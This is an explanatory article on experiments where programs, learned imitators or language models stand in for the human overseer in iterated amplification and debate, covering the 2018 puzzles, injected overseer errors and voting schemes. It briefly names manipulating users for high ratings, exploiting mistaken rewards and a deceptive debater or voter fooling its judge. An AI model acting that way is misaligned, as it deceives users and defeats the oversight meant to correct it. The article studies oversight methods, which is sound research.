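# Programs and language models standing in for the human overseer in iterated amplification experiments

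## What does the human do in iterated amplification, and why replace them in experiments?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks too hard for any person to do or judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, the person combines the answers, and the system then trains on the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported the first machine learning experiments on the method. In those experiments, a hand-written program did the splitting and combining instead of a person, and most experiments since then have also replaced the person with a program or a language model. How much we can learn from such experiments depends on the person's intended role in the method.

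A machine learning system needs a training signal, which is a measure of how well it is doing. In Go, a computer can produce this signal itself because the rules determine who won. For tasks such as labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can provide it by demonstrating the task or grading attempts. Christiano and colleagues focused on a remaining class of tasks they called "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy, securing a large computer network or designing a city's transit system. Nobody can take in enough of a transit plan to grade it on sight. A city could build the system and wait, but evidence about its long-term health would take ten years to arrive. The usual alternative is to grade on something easier to measure that tends to correlate with the real goal, such as user satisfaction. However, a system trained hard on satisfaction scores may learn to keep up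 false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues work through the example of deciding which of two transit designs is better. The person who receives the question is the overseer, H, and the model being trained is the learner, X. Before answering, H asks one copy of X to compare how useful the two designs are, another to compare their total cost, and another to look for risks in each. H then reads the replies and decides on an answer. H and the copies together are called Amplify^H(X), and this half of the round is called amplification.

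The other half is distillation, in which X trains to predict the answer the team reached through the subquestions, given only the original question. If the training works, a single copy of X can do in one step roughly what H and several copies did in many, and H can use the improved copies on harder questions.

X starts out answering at random, so H gets no useful help from it and answers only the small questions a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into small ones for X. X learns those answers too, and the range of questions it can answer grows. In the transit case, H might compare construction costs by having X find similar projects and estimate how this one differs from them. Once X can make that comparison in one step, H can use it, along with comparisons of maintenance and disruption from construction,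 to compare total costs.

At every stage, the team needs to be only modestly better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies that together do 10% better than one would still give a useful signal, and that the copies can work one after another when a problem can't be split into parallel parts. But a person must be able to coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one. The researchers argue that this is possible because human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, but they leave a convincing demonstration for later.

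*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the scheme, compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure consults the network many times to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict the moves the search chooses. The search is a fixed algorithm. Cotra writes that the corresponding step in iterated amplification is an interactive process directed by human decisions, and need not follow a procedure that could be written down once and reused. When an experiment puts a program in the human role, this step is a fixed algorithm, as in AlphaGo Zero, but there is no outside score such as winning the game.

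Christiano and colleagues also put a second model between the person, H, and the learner, X. Each time H works through a question, the computer stores a transcript containing the question Q, each subquestion with its answer (Q₁, A₁ through Qₖ, Aₖ), and H's final answer A. The second model, an overseer predictor called H', trains on these transcripts to produce the subquestions and final answers that H would produce. H' then generates X's training data in H's place. This saves much of the person's time, because learning to imitate how someone splits questions and combines answers should take far fewer examples than learning whole tasks. The person is still needed throughout training, because X's subanswers change as it improves, and H' needs fresh transcripts showing how H reacts to them.

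### The overseer's three jobs

The overseer chooses the subquestions, combines the answers, and supplies the value judgements that define a good answer. Some questions require no value judgements. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses multiplication as a toy example. To multiply 384 by 19, someone has to choose to split the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and know to add the results, 5,700 and 1,596, to get 7,296. The transit designs require value judgements at nearly every step, such as how much extra cost a more punctual service is worth, which risks are acceptable, and how heavily to count a cost that falls due decades from now.

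The overseer also makes these judgements when choosing subquestions, before weighing the answers. An overseer who never asks about disruption during construction, for example, has in effect given it a weight of zero. The three jobs therefore overlap in practice, and a stand-in that chooses the subquestions on a real-world task also makes some of the value judgements.

Christiano and colleagues argued for a human overseer because the tasks they care about have no external measure of a good answer. The only definition available is implicit in how a person combines the subanswers. They hoped that X, the model being trained, would learn the person's values while it learned to be competent. They also expected the person's work to change as X grew more capable, since X could then propose useful subquestions and help weigh the considerations.

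Researchers still discuss the idea under other names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes "amplified oversight", in which researchers take a question that is too hard to supervise and reduce it to ones they think people can supervise. It also raises the concern that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case researchers might have to model the bias and correct for it.

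### HCH and factored cognition

If distillation worked perfectly, X would answer every question just as H would with X's help, and the X giving that help would do the same, and so on. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes this limit as a massive tree of humans who consult each other to answer questions. Christiano named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". No real system will reach this limit, since it assumes infinite data, model size and training time, but it makes the goal of amplification precise. Hubinger thinks that whether the tree would give answers people should want depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow. If a hand-written program replaces the human at every node, HCH becomes an ordinary recursive algorithm, with no counterpart to the question about the humans.

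Factored cognition is the more practical question of whether people can solve large problems through small tasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. The non-profit research organisation Ought took it up as its main project, and Andreas Stuhlmüller set out the plan in a talk in May 2018. Each participant gets a question in a workspace and a short time limit, such as 15 minutes. They may reply, make notes on a scratchpad, or send subquestions to other participants, who work under the same rules. The only work they see from others is the question they were given and the answers to their subquestions.

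Distillation is necessary because such a tree quickly grows too large for people to work through. If every workspace leads to two subquestions, a tree that runs ten levels below the first question contains 2,047 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, a single answer takes more than 500 hours of labour, and another level doubles that. A model that has learned to give the tree's answers directly makes the labour manageable, provided it has learned them faithfully.

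Stuhlmüller also observed that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm. If factored cognition fails on a problem, it will therefore be because people could not come up with the right procedure by composing short tasks. He thought that problems from halfway through a mathematics textbook might be especially hard, because a reader normally spends weeks building up the concepts needed for them, and each participant has only 15 minutes. A hand-written program in the overseer's place already contains the procedure, so using one does not test whether people could come up with it, which is the step Ought considered doubtful.

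### Why experimenters use a stand-in

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the first experiments, gives two reasons for leaving people out. Tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype, and using an actual human "introduces complications", so the researchers had not done it yet, though they planned to. OpenAI did not explain the complications, but several are easy to infer from the method.

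The most obvious reason to replace the human is the time required. Even with the overseer predictor standing in for H most of the time, Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H for each of their toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. At one minute per call, the largest of these would have taken a person 400 hours, and they expected realistic tasks to need many more calls. People would also need training, because the way they usually solve problems is unlikely to yield the most useful decompositions, as Evans and colleagues remark. Researchers would first have to find out which kinds of decomposition help.

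A stand-in also makes experiments faster, so researchers can try many more variations. *Artificial sandwiching*, a 2022 post by Sam Bowman, proposes using a weaker model in place of the human in a related type of experiment, where a non-expert tries to get good work out of a more capable but unreliable AI assistant. A commenter on the post imagined experiments that take an hour instead of a week. The hope was to test techniques quickly with models and then adapt them for people. Experiments with models can also be much larger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by language models.

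Another reason to use a program is repeatability. It applies the same rule to the same question every time, so when a result changes, the experimenter can look for the cause in the learner or the training settings. People get tired, learn as they go and differ from one another. When Stuhlmüller explained how a model might imitate the participants in Ought's workspaces, he assumed for simplicity that all humans were essentially identical, and called the assumption "obviously false". *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a paper on juries of language models, lists human variability and cost among the reasons for the common practice of having one model grade another's output. It also warns that a single model judge has its own biases, which affect every verdict, and repetition does not remove them.

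The best scientific reason for using a program is probably that it can be paired with tasks whose answers are known. Christiano and colleagues could check X against the truth and compare it with a model trained on correct answers from the start. Neither check is possible on a real transit question. An errorless overseer also rules out bad decomposition as the cause if X fails to learn. However, the overseer's values play no part in a task with a computable right answer, and results on tasks that a short program can split are little evidence about tasks that only a person could split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their experiments don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

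### The kinds of stand-in

Stand-ins differ in how much of the overseer's work they do.

| Stand-in | Chooses subquestions? | Combines answers? | Supplies value judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errorless program (a "decomposition oracle") | Yes, by a correct rule that a programmer wrote | Yes, by a correct rule | No; the task fixes the right answer |
| Program with injected errors | Yes, with mistakes of a kind and frequency that the experimenter sets | Yes, with mistakes set in the same way | No; a mistake is a departure from the correct rule |
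| Learned imitator of the overseer (H') | Yes, by predicting what the overseer would ask | Yes, by predicting what the overseer would conclude | Only those implicit in the decisions it copies |
| Language model | Yes, if its instructions ask for it | Yes, if its instructions ask for it | Yes, but they come from its training and instructions |

An experiment can combine these. In the 2018 work, the overseer was a program that made no errors, and H' learned to imitate it. X therefore trained on answers from an imitation of a stand-in, and H' had no human values to pick up. The learner can also fill in for the overseer directly. Hubinger suggests letting it play H for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and considers the result effectively the same procedure. That seems right only as long as the model's confidence reliably predicts whether it would do what the person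 would have done.

Experiments began using language models in the human's role partly because no one knows how to write a program that decomposes some kinds of tasks. Evans and colleagues recommended starting with decompositions from an algorithm and moving to human ones later, but they could not say what a suitable algorithm would look like for advanced mathematics problems in ordinary language, and they thought nobody could write one for common-sense reasoning. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) says that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong model to split them into subtasks that a human-level AI can easily judge. A language model can at least attempt the whole transit question, including how much a punctual service is worth. Its answer on that point will reflect its training and prompt, and may differ from what the city's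 residents would say.

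## How does a hand-coded program play the overseer?

For the first amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues hand-coded the overseer, H, as a short rule for splitting a question into subquestions. They wrote a separate rule for each of five computer science puzzles, and each rule works only on its own puzzle. In all five, the learner, X, receives a block of data called the context and answers questions about it. H never sees the whole context. It can look up one fact at a time by asking a primitive question, which the computer answers immediately and correctly, and it sends its other questions to X.

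This restriction imitates a situation the researchers expected people to face. Someone who can't take in a hundred-page design document may still know what to ask about it, and can keep breaking the questions into smaller ones until each depends on a single fact.

### Five puzzles and their splitting rules

Puzzle size grows from 8 to 64 during training. The table describes the puzzles at full size and simplifies the rules for shortest path and union find. A permutation, written σ, maps each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two elements mapped to the same one.

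| Task | Context | Question | Primitive questions | H's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 elements | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Where does σ send x? | Ask for half the power twice in a row; if k is odd, apply σ once more |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z), and a table of values for f | What is the value of x? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up the definition, ask for the values of y and z, look up f for those values |
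| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | What is the sum over all strings that match `0**1*0`? | What is the value for one string? | Replace the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, ask for both sums and add them |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | What is a random neighbour of x? Does a link run from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, add 1 |
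| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each tree | Which label is in the same tree as x? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label in that point's tree |

### A sixth power worked by hand

Permutation powering is the easiest of these to follow on paper. For example, a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 might send 1 to 5, 2 to 8, 3 to 6, 4 to 7, 5 to 2, 6 to 4, 7 to 1 and 8 to 3. The question is σ⁶(1), the number reached from 1 after applying σ six times. Applying σ one step at a time gives 5, 2, 8, 3, 6 and 4, so the answer is 4.

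H's rule has one line for even powers and one for odd powers:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find a sixth power, H has to ask X for two third powers, because six is twice three. X can supply them only after it has learned to compute third powers by training on answers that H worked out from lookups.

| Stage | Question | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: H answers cubes | σ(1)? | Lookup | 5 |
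| | σ(5)? | Lookup | 2 |
| | σ(2)? | Lookup | 8 |
| | σ³(1)? | H, from those three lookups | 8 |
| | σ(8)? | Lookup | 3 |
| | σ(3)? | Lookup | 6 |
| | σ(6)? | Lookup | 4 |
| | σ³(8)? | H, from those three lookups | 4 |
| Later: X has learned to cube | σ³(1)? | X | 8 |
| | σ³(8)? | X | 4 |
| | σ⁶(1)? | H, from X's two answers | 4 |

In the experiment, each context contains a new random permutation, so X has to learn to cube whatever permutation it receives rather than memorise that σ³(1) is 8. Once X can also give sixth powers in one step, H can use those to work out twelfth and thirteenth powers.

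Suppose X mistakenly gives 6 for σ³(1). H then asks for σ³(6), which is 1, and answers 1 to the original question. This answer is wrong even though H applied its rule perfectly. H's rule includes no check that would catch the mistake, so X trains on the wrong answer. Even with an overseer that makes no errors, the training data contains errors as long as X makes them.

Christiano and colleagues tracked this effect by plotting accuracy separately for small and large powers. The team's accuracy at each level was slightly below X's accuracy one level down, because the team needs several correct answers from X. If X got 95% of cubes right and its mistakes were independent, the team would get only about 90% of sixth powers right. X was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. X learned squares and cubes first, since H needs no help with them, and powers between 32 and 63 last. The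 errors did not accumulate enough to stop X from learning, probably because X kept practising the small powers while it learned the large ones.

Splitting questions would not save work by itself here. If H broke every question down to lookups, σ⁶ would take six of them and σ⁶³ would take 63, as many as applying σ repeatedly. A wildcard question with six asterisks would need all 64 values. X saves work by learning to answer in one step. Because X trains only on questions and final answers, it may learn a method unrelated to H's rule.

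### Why shortest paths are harder to split

Halving a power always brings H closer to questions it can look up. The distance from x to y is harder to split, because H needs a point on the shortest path between them, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

The full program for the question "How far is it from x to y?" runs as follows:

1. Check whether a link runs from x to y. If it does, answer 1.
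2. Ask X for the first point on the path from x to y, and call it z.
3. Check whether a link runs from x to z. If none does, answer "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, add 1, and give that as the answer.

In any of the five puzzles, H returns the special symbol "?" when X's replies are inconsistent or don't lead to an answer. Here, X has proposed a first step that doesn't exist.

H also has to answer the question it passed to X in step 2, "What is the first point on the path from x to y?", or X would have nothing to learn it from. There is no smaller question to ask, so H puts the same question back to X and treats the reply as a candidate. It gets another candidate either by asking X again or by drawing a random neighbour of x. If only one candidate is a real neighbour of x, H returns that one, and if neither is, it returns a random neighbour. If both are, H asks X how far each is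 from y and returns the closer. (The published listing has H measure the distance to z, which must be a slip for y, since z is one of the candidates.)

In a small network with links from A to B, A to C, B to D, D to E and C to E, the shortest path from A to E goes through C. Early in training, X may output B as the first point on the path. If H draws C as the random neighbour, it queries X for the distances from B and from C to E. If X returns 2 and 1, H outputs C, and X trains on that better answer instead of its own.

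The rule therefore improves X's guesses gradually, without ever breaking the question into smaller ones. It depends on X already being able to compare distances, which X learns first for neighbouring points, from H's own link checks, and then for points farther apart. It also depends on luck, though not much at this scale. With 128 links among 64 points, each point has two outgoing links on average, so a random draw will often pick the right one.

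Evans and colleagues give a simpler textbook rule: to find the distance from s to t, consider every point with a link to t, find the distance from s to each, add the last step, and take the smallest total. But this rule requires H to go through all the neighbours of t, whereas Christiano and colleagues allowed H a fixed number of subquestions and showed it only random neighbours. Their program is complicated partly because the overseer sees very little of the data. They used similar ideas for union find.

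### Training the overseer predictor

The experiments ran four processes in parallel:

1. H and X answer a sampled question together, and the computer stores the transcript.
2. The overseer predictor, H', trains on the transcripts.
3. H' and X answer further sampled questions together, and the computer stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these stored pairs.

The processes run at the same time because H' needs fresh transcripts as X improves. Changes in X can make training unstable, since X learns from answers it helped to produce. Christiano and colleagues therefore had H' consult an average of X's recent versions over about 1,000 training batches, and early tests suggested that this helped.

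Like H, the predictor H' sees only the sequence of questions and answers, not the whole context. It can copy symbols from earlier in the sequence. In the sixth-power example, it has to turn a question about σ⁶(1) into one about σ³(1), put X's reply into another question about σ³, and copy out the last reply. The exponents are in binary, so halving six (110) only requires dropping the last digit, which leaves three (11). If the dropped digit is 1, σ has to be applied once more at the end.

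H' can learn its job from far fewer examples than X because none of that job depends on the permutation. X has to learn to trace any permutation of 64 elements through as many as 63 steps.

| Task | Calls to H during training |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

The puzzles with the most complicated rules needed the most calls. Wildcard search needed 10,000 calls even though its rule is short, perhaps because H' had to learn addition from examples in which every whole number had its own symbol.

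Supervised learning, in which X trains on correct answers from the start, needed tens of millions of examples. Even ten million is about 400 times the number of calls to H for shortest path and 1,700 times the number for sequential assignments. But amplification did not let X learn from less data. A run of 100,000 batches, each with 50 contexts and up to 64 questions per context, trains X on up to 320 million questions, counting repeats. Each stored question-answer pair was used about ten times, so H' and X had to produce up to 32 million pairs. H' did nearly all of the work that H would otherwise have done to produce them.

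Christiano and colleagues expected the same advantage on realistic tasks, although predicting a person's decisions might take a high-quality language model. Some later evidence supports the general idea. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Vicuna-13B, to imitate a larger one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, in either writing subquestions or answering them. On a set of school mathematics problems, the large model scored 65.1% when it did both jobs. The score was 67.0% when the small model wrote the subquestions and 49.0% when it answered them. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the corresponding scores were 55.7, 55.2 and 13.4.

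Wu and colleagues suggest that answering a question draws on far more stored knowledge than splitting it into subquestions does. However, their small model learned only to write the subquestions, and the answering model combined the results. H' also has to learn to combine results, which includes imitating value judgements when the overseer is human.

### How well X learned

On all five puzzles, X came close to the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. OpenAI said the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. The puzzles all have direct solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know.

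Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because producing the training answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. The computer runs X and H' between three and ten times each to produce one answer, and X then trains on that answer about ten times. The researchers kept the training time the same by producing the answers on a separate machine.

The researchers also took care not to let the correct answers influence training indirectly. X began with puzzles of size 8, and the size went up whenever X predicted at least 85% of the stored answers. Those answers came from H' and X, so deciding when to increase the size did not require the correct answers. The researchers left "?" answers out of this calculation, because otherwise a model that had only learned to reply "?" to everything difficult would seem to be doing well. The supervised model needed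 the same gradual increase in size to learn in a reasonable time.

The results are good evidence that the training loop can work. X was trained on a target that changed as it learned, with no outside score to correct it, and its answers still ended up close to the truth. Training could have failed, because early errors could have spread from X to the team and back.

### What the program makes easy

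The hand-coded H applies the same correct rule every time, so H' learns from thousands of consistent examples. People might split the same question in several ways, some of them poor, and H' would have to predict which one they would choose. Later experimenters tested part of this difference by programming H to make mistakes.

Knowing the rule also lets the researchers choose the right practice questions. X has to practise every kind of question that H might ask it, as well as the ones that interest the researchers. In permutation powering, the researchers gave equal weight to powers of 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. Halving a power leads to the group below, so X got plenty of practice at each stage. If they had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, squares and cubes would have made up about 3% of the questions instead of 20%, although all the higher powers depend on them.

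Nobody could plan the practice for the transit question this way, because nobody knows in advance everything a person would ask. Christiano and colleagues write that the designer of a realistic system would start from the questions of real interest and then have to build a suitable wider set. If that set left out some subquestions, X would answer them without practice, and H would rely on those answers.

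Each puzzle also needs only one way of splitting questions. Evans and colleagues point out that Christiano's team trained a new model for each puzzle, and that each model broke its problems into smaller ones of the same kind. A question about distance leads to more questions about paths and distances, whereas the transit question leads to questions about construction costs, passenger numbers, interest rates and the needs of different neighbourhoods. One X would have to handle all of these.

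Primitive questions also ensure that H gets the facts right when it looks them up. A city planner, by contrast, might misread a page of a cost report, or the page might be wrong. The computer could also check X's answers against the correct ones.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split real tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy decompositions such tasks would require. They also expected that in many important applications, X would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the amplified system. That would be a harder test, because training would push X towards any answer that earned a high reward, including answers the reward function scored too highly by mistake.

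### Efficient and inefficient programs

We could still learn more about amplification from a program than we did from these five, depending on how well the program itself can solve the problem. Evans and colleagues distinguish programs that efficiently solve every problem of a given type from programs that would take far too long on all but small cases.

An efficient program can solve the shortest path problem. The simple recursive rule would repeat a great deal of work if applied directly, but a standard algorithm avoids this by storing the distances it has already found. A neural network is unlikely to do better than that algorithm. Experiments with such a program are useful for studying the training method itself, such as how it copes with noisy data or which ways of splitting problems make it more robust.

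Evans and colleagues proposed extending this approach to computer-generated high-school mathematics problems. The software builds each problem from simpler parts, so running it in reverse could suggest ways to break the problem down. In 2019, the best model trained directly on correct answers solved 76% of new problems of the kind it was trained on, but only 50% of those with larger numbers or more parts. Amplification might do better on these harder problems if X could split them up instead of having to answer in a single step. The experiment would test whether amplification helps on problems outside the training range, which Christiano's team did not try to measure.

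An inefficient program could give a more impressive result. A computer can in principle find a proof of a formally stated theorem by searching through all possible proofs, but for most theorems the search would never finish. If X learned to give the results of long searches in one step, it could solve problems that the program could not solve in practice. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero did something similar with the enormous tree of possible games. An experiment with such a program would test whether amplification can produce abilities that the overseer lacks, although the overseer would still be a program with a fixed rule.

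Even a perfect program doesn't guarantee success. Evans and colleagues note that no model can, in general, compress an exponentially large tree of steps into one step. AlphaZero's network, for example, plays Go very well but not perfectly. If the model X fails on a hard problem, it might therefore have had a good overseer but been unable to learn what the overseer's method produced.

### An image classifier as the judge

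OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) made a similar substitution in *AI safety via debate* to test debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. They replaced the person with an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. The two debaters see the whole image. One names the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels to the classifier, which then chooses between the two digits.

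The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from six random pixels with no debate. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Part of this improvement comes from the rules, because the judge picks from only two digits in the debate instead of all ten. The liar gets some advantage in return, since the researchers counted a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge picked from all ten digits, and the liar did not have to name one in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. Accuracy then rose only to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This version is a fairer comparison with the unaided judge, and it still shows a benefit from debate.

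Unlike the program in the amplification experiments, this judge makes many mistakes. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink. The debaters could also learn exactly how the judge would react by testing thousands of possible continuations on it before each move, which would be impossible with a human judge.

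In OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, Amodei and Irving wrote that the judges should eventually be people, or models trained on a limited number of human judgements, not models that "metaphorically represent humans". The experiment led to some further work with machine judges, including a study by Kovařík, mentioned in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), that used debate to train an image classifier.

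### Later work on the same set-up

The amplification experiments had fewer direct successors. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method. Christiano published the code. *Usable implementation of IDA available*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, announced a modified version that other people could easily run. That version made the experiments with deliberate overseer errors possible. No published study appears to have repeated the five puzzles with people in H's place.

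Researchers have adopted the idea of splitting tasks more often than they have adopted the full training loop. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) mentions later work on factored cognition and on summarising long texts piece by piece. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the techniques "proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks".

The recent work most similar to the 2018 experiments has no overseer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models on correct answers to easy problems, then had them answer slightly harder ones and train on their own answers. A model that started with additions of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order, progressed to 100 digits this way. On harder tasks, such as finding the shortest path through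 a maze, errors accumulated until the method failed, unless the researchers filtered the answers. When they trained three models and kept only the answers on which all three agreed, the models learned to solve mazes with paths roughly three times as long as those in the original examples.

This raises a doubt about how much H's splitting contributed in 2018. X might have made some of its progress by extending what it already knew to slightly harder questions, as these models did. The two cases differ because Lee and colleagues started their maze models with five million correct answers and used mazes with only one route between any two points, so the models never had to compare routes. But Christiano and colleagues compared amplification only with supervised learning. They could have tested what the splitting added by training another X on the questions H can answer from lookups alone, then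 letting that model label the harder ones itself.

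## What happens when a scripted overseer is made to err?

A hand-coded overseer normally makes no mistakes, but an experimenter can add some at a chosen rate and watch how they spread. Even a low rate can do a lot of damage in permutation powering. To find a 63rd power by repeated halving, the overseer H needs two 31st powers, each of which needs two 15th powers, and so on down to sixteen cubes, which H works out from lookups. If no learner can yet skip any of this work, H handles 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions. If each question counts as one decision and H gets each decision wrong 1% of the time, all 31 are right with probability 0.99³¹, or about 73%, so about 27% of answers fail.

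One error is enough to make the answer wrong, because a permutation never sends two elements to the same place. A wrong value therefore stays wrong through every later step unless another error undoes the first. In some of the other puzzles, an error is slightly less likely to make the answer wrong. In sequential assignments, for example, the function f has only eight possible values, so if f is random, H can look up f for a wrong input and still get the right output about one time in eight.

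### Voting on each decision

The standard remedy in computing is to do the work three times and take the majority answer. If three independent copies of H vote on a decision, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Over 31 decisions, the failure rate is about 0.9%, but the copies must make 93 decisions in total instead of 31.

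The copies have to vote at every decision. Running the whole calculation three times and comparing only the final answers also takes 93 decisions, but about 18% of the time at least two of the three answers will be wrong.

The improvement also depends on the copies making different mistakes. In the table, each copy still errs on 1% of decisions, but all three make some of those errors together.

| Share of each copy's errors that all three make together | Failure rate for a 63rd power, after voting |
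|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One in ten | 3.8% |
| Half | 15% |
| All | 27% |

When the copies share every mistake, voting changes nothing. If even one error in ten is shared, the failure rate is about four times as high as it would be if none were shared. Experimenters can measure how much different language models share their errors, and some have.

Voting can also increase errors. If a question is so confusing that each copy gets it wrong 60% of the time, the majority gets it wrong 65% of the time. A low average error rate doesn't rule this out, because a few confusing questions could account for most of the errors.

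### Christiano's "reliability amplification"

In October 2016, two years before the first experiments, Paul Christiano pointed out that combining many fast, weak agents into a slow, strong one makes the result more capable but also gives it more chances to fail, and that each further round adds more. He proposed a complementary step, "reliability amplification", which turns an agent that usually works into one that works much more often.

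In his version, three copies of the agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random. Suppose each copy has a small probability ε of being badly wrong, or even hostile. The probability of two bad copies is roughly 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability of one bad copy is about 3ε, and if the group then picked a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time. The group would therefore fail with probability of about ε, no better than a single copy. To do better, the two good copies must recognise each other's proposals as good more often than chance.

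This is harder than voting on a permutation, where there is only one right answer for the good copies to agree on. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't settle on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%. Plans with several steps are harder still, because the group may adopt an action that makes sense only as part of one copy's plan, and if that copy fails at the next step, the others can't continue the plan. The scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, since a much cleverer bad copy could steer the discussion. Arguing also takes time away from the problem.

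Voting therefore makes the system more reliable but somewhat less capable, and combining agents has the opposite effect. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would improve both reliability and capability overall. He thought this plausible but uncertain, and wrote that if it didn't work, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole idea of building a strong, trustworthy agent out of weak ones.

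Others have since used the voting half of the idea with language models. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have several language-model checkers vote on whether an output is acceptable, and generate new outputs until enough checkers approve one. Their method estimates costs and failure rates, then looks for the cheapest settings that reach a target failure rate. The votes vary because a model's replies are random, so more checks help catch an unsafe output only if a checker sometimes rejects it.

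*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the chance of success for a related chain, in which a model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step safer but require more steps, and the paper calculates the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. In its examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% against the weaker player.

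### Möhn's experiments with overseer failures

Christiano also thought amplification might not need a separate reliability step if the learner trains by reinforcement learning. Such a learner is trained to earn a high reward from the overseer rather than to copy the overseer's answers. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bad action would still earn a low reward, so the learner should still avoid it.

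Richard Möhn, a programmer, started the Farlamp project (short for "failures in RL-based amplification") in 2019 with funding from Christiano. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail, and measure how the overall failure rate changed. He wanted to find out when amplification needs explicit reliability amplification. He later decided to try overseer failures in the existing supervised version first.

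In the experiments he completed, Möhn trained a tiny model on easy cases of permutation powering and compared its learning curves at different rates of overseer failure. When the overseer made no errors, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy in about 4,000 training steps, whereas a 2018 run used 100,000 batches. He wanted each run to finish in under half an hour on an ordinary processor. The small scale let him find and fix mistakes quickly, but he acknowledged that it would not yield many insights.

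He found it encouraging that the learner, X, became more reliable than its overseer. He used "overseer" to mean the whole team that produces X's training answers, made up of the overseer predictor H' and copies of X.

Christiano and colleagues had found the reverse in 2018, with X always less accurate than the team. The two findings are compatible. When H makes no errors, the team's wrong answers come mostly from X's own weaknesses, which X can't overcome by copying the team. Möhn's overseer added errors unrelated to X's abilities, so X could be more accurate than the team by failing to copy them.

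Some of Möhn's remaining results only confirmed that he had understood the code and how the model learned. He discarded the others because his own mistakes and misunderstandings had made them useless, although he was glad to have found these errors before running more expensive experiments.

The project ended soon afterwards, when Möhn ran out of funding. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that Christiano's money covered nine months of work up to January 2020, and that two other funds then rejected his applications. He writes that his results "weren't obviously good enough" to persuade Christiano to continue funding him, and blames this partly on having started research before he had learned enough machine learning. He left an analysis of how to build the reinforcement learning version but no results from it, so his original question is still open. His evidence is a single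 observation from a tiny model on one easy puzzle. That would be weak on its own, but there is a good reason to expect the same thing in larger models.

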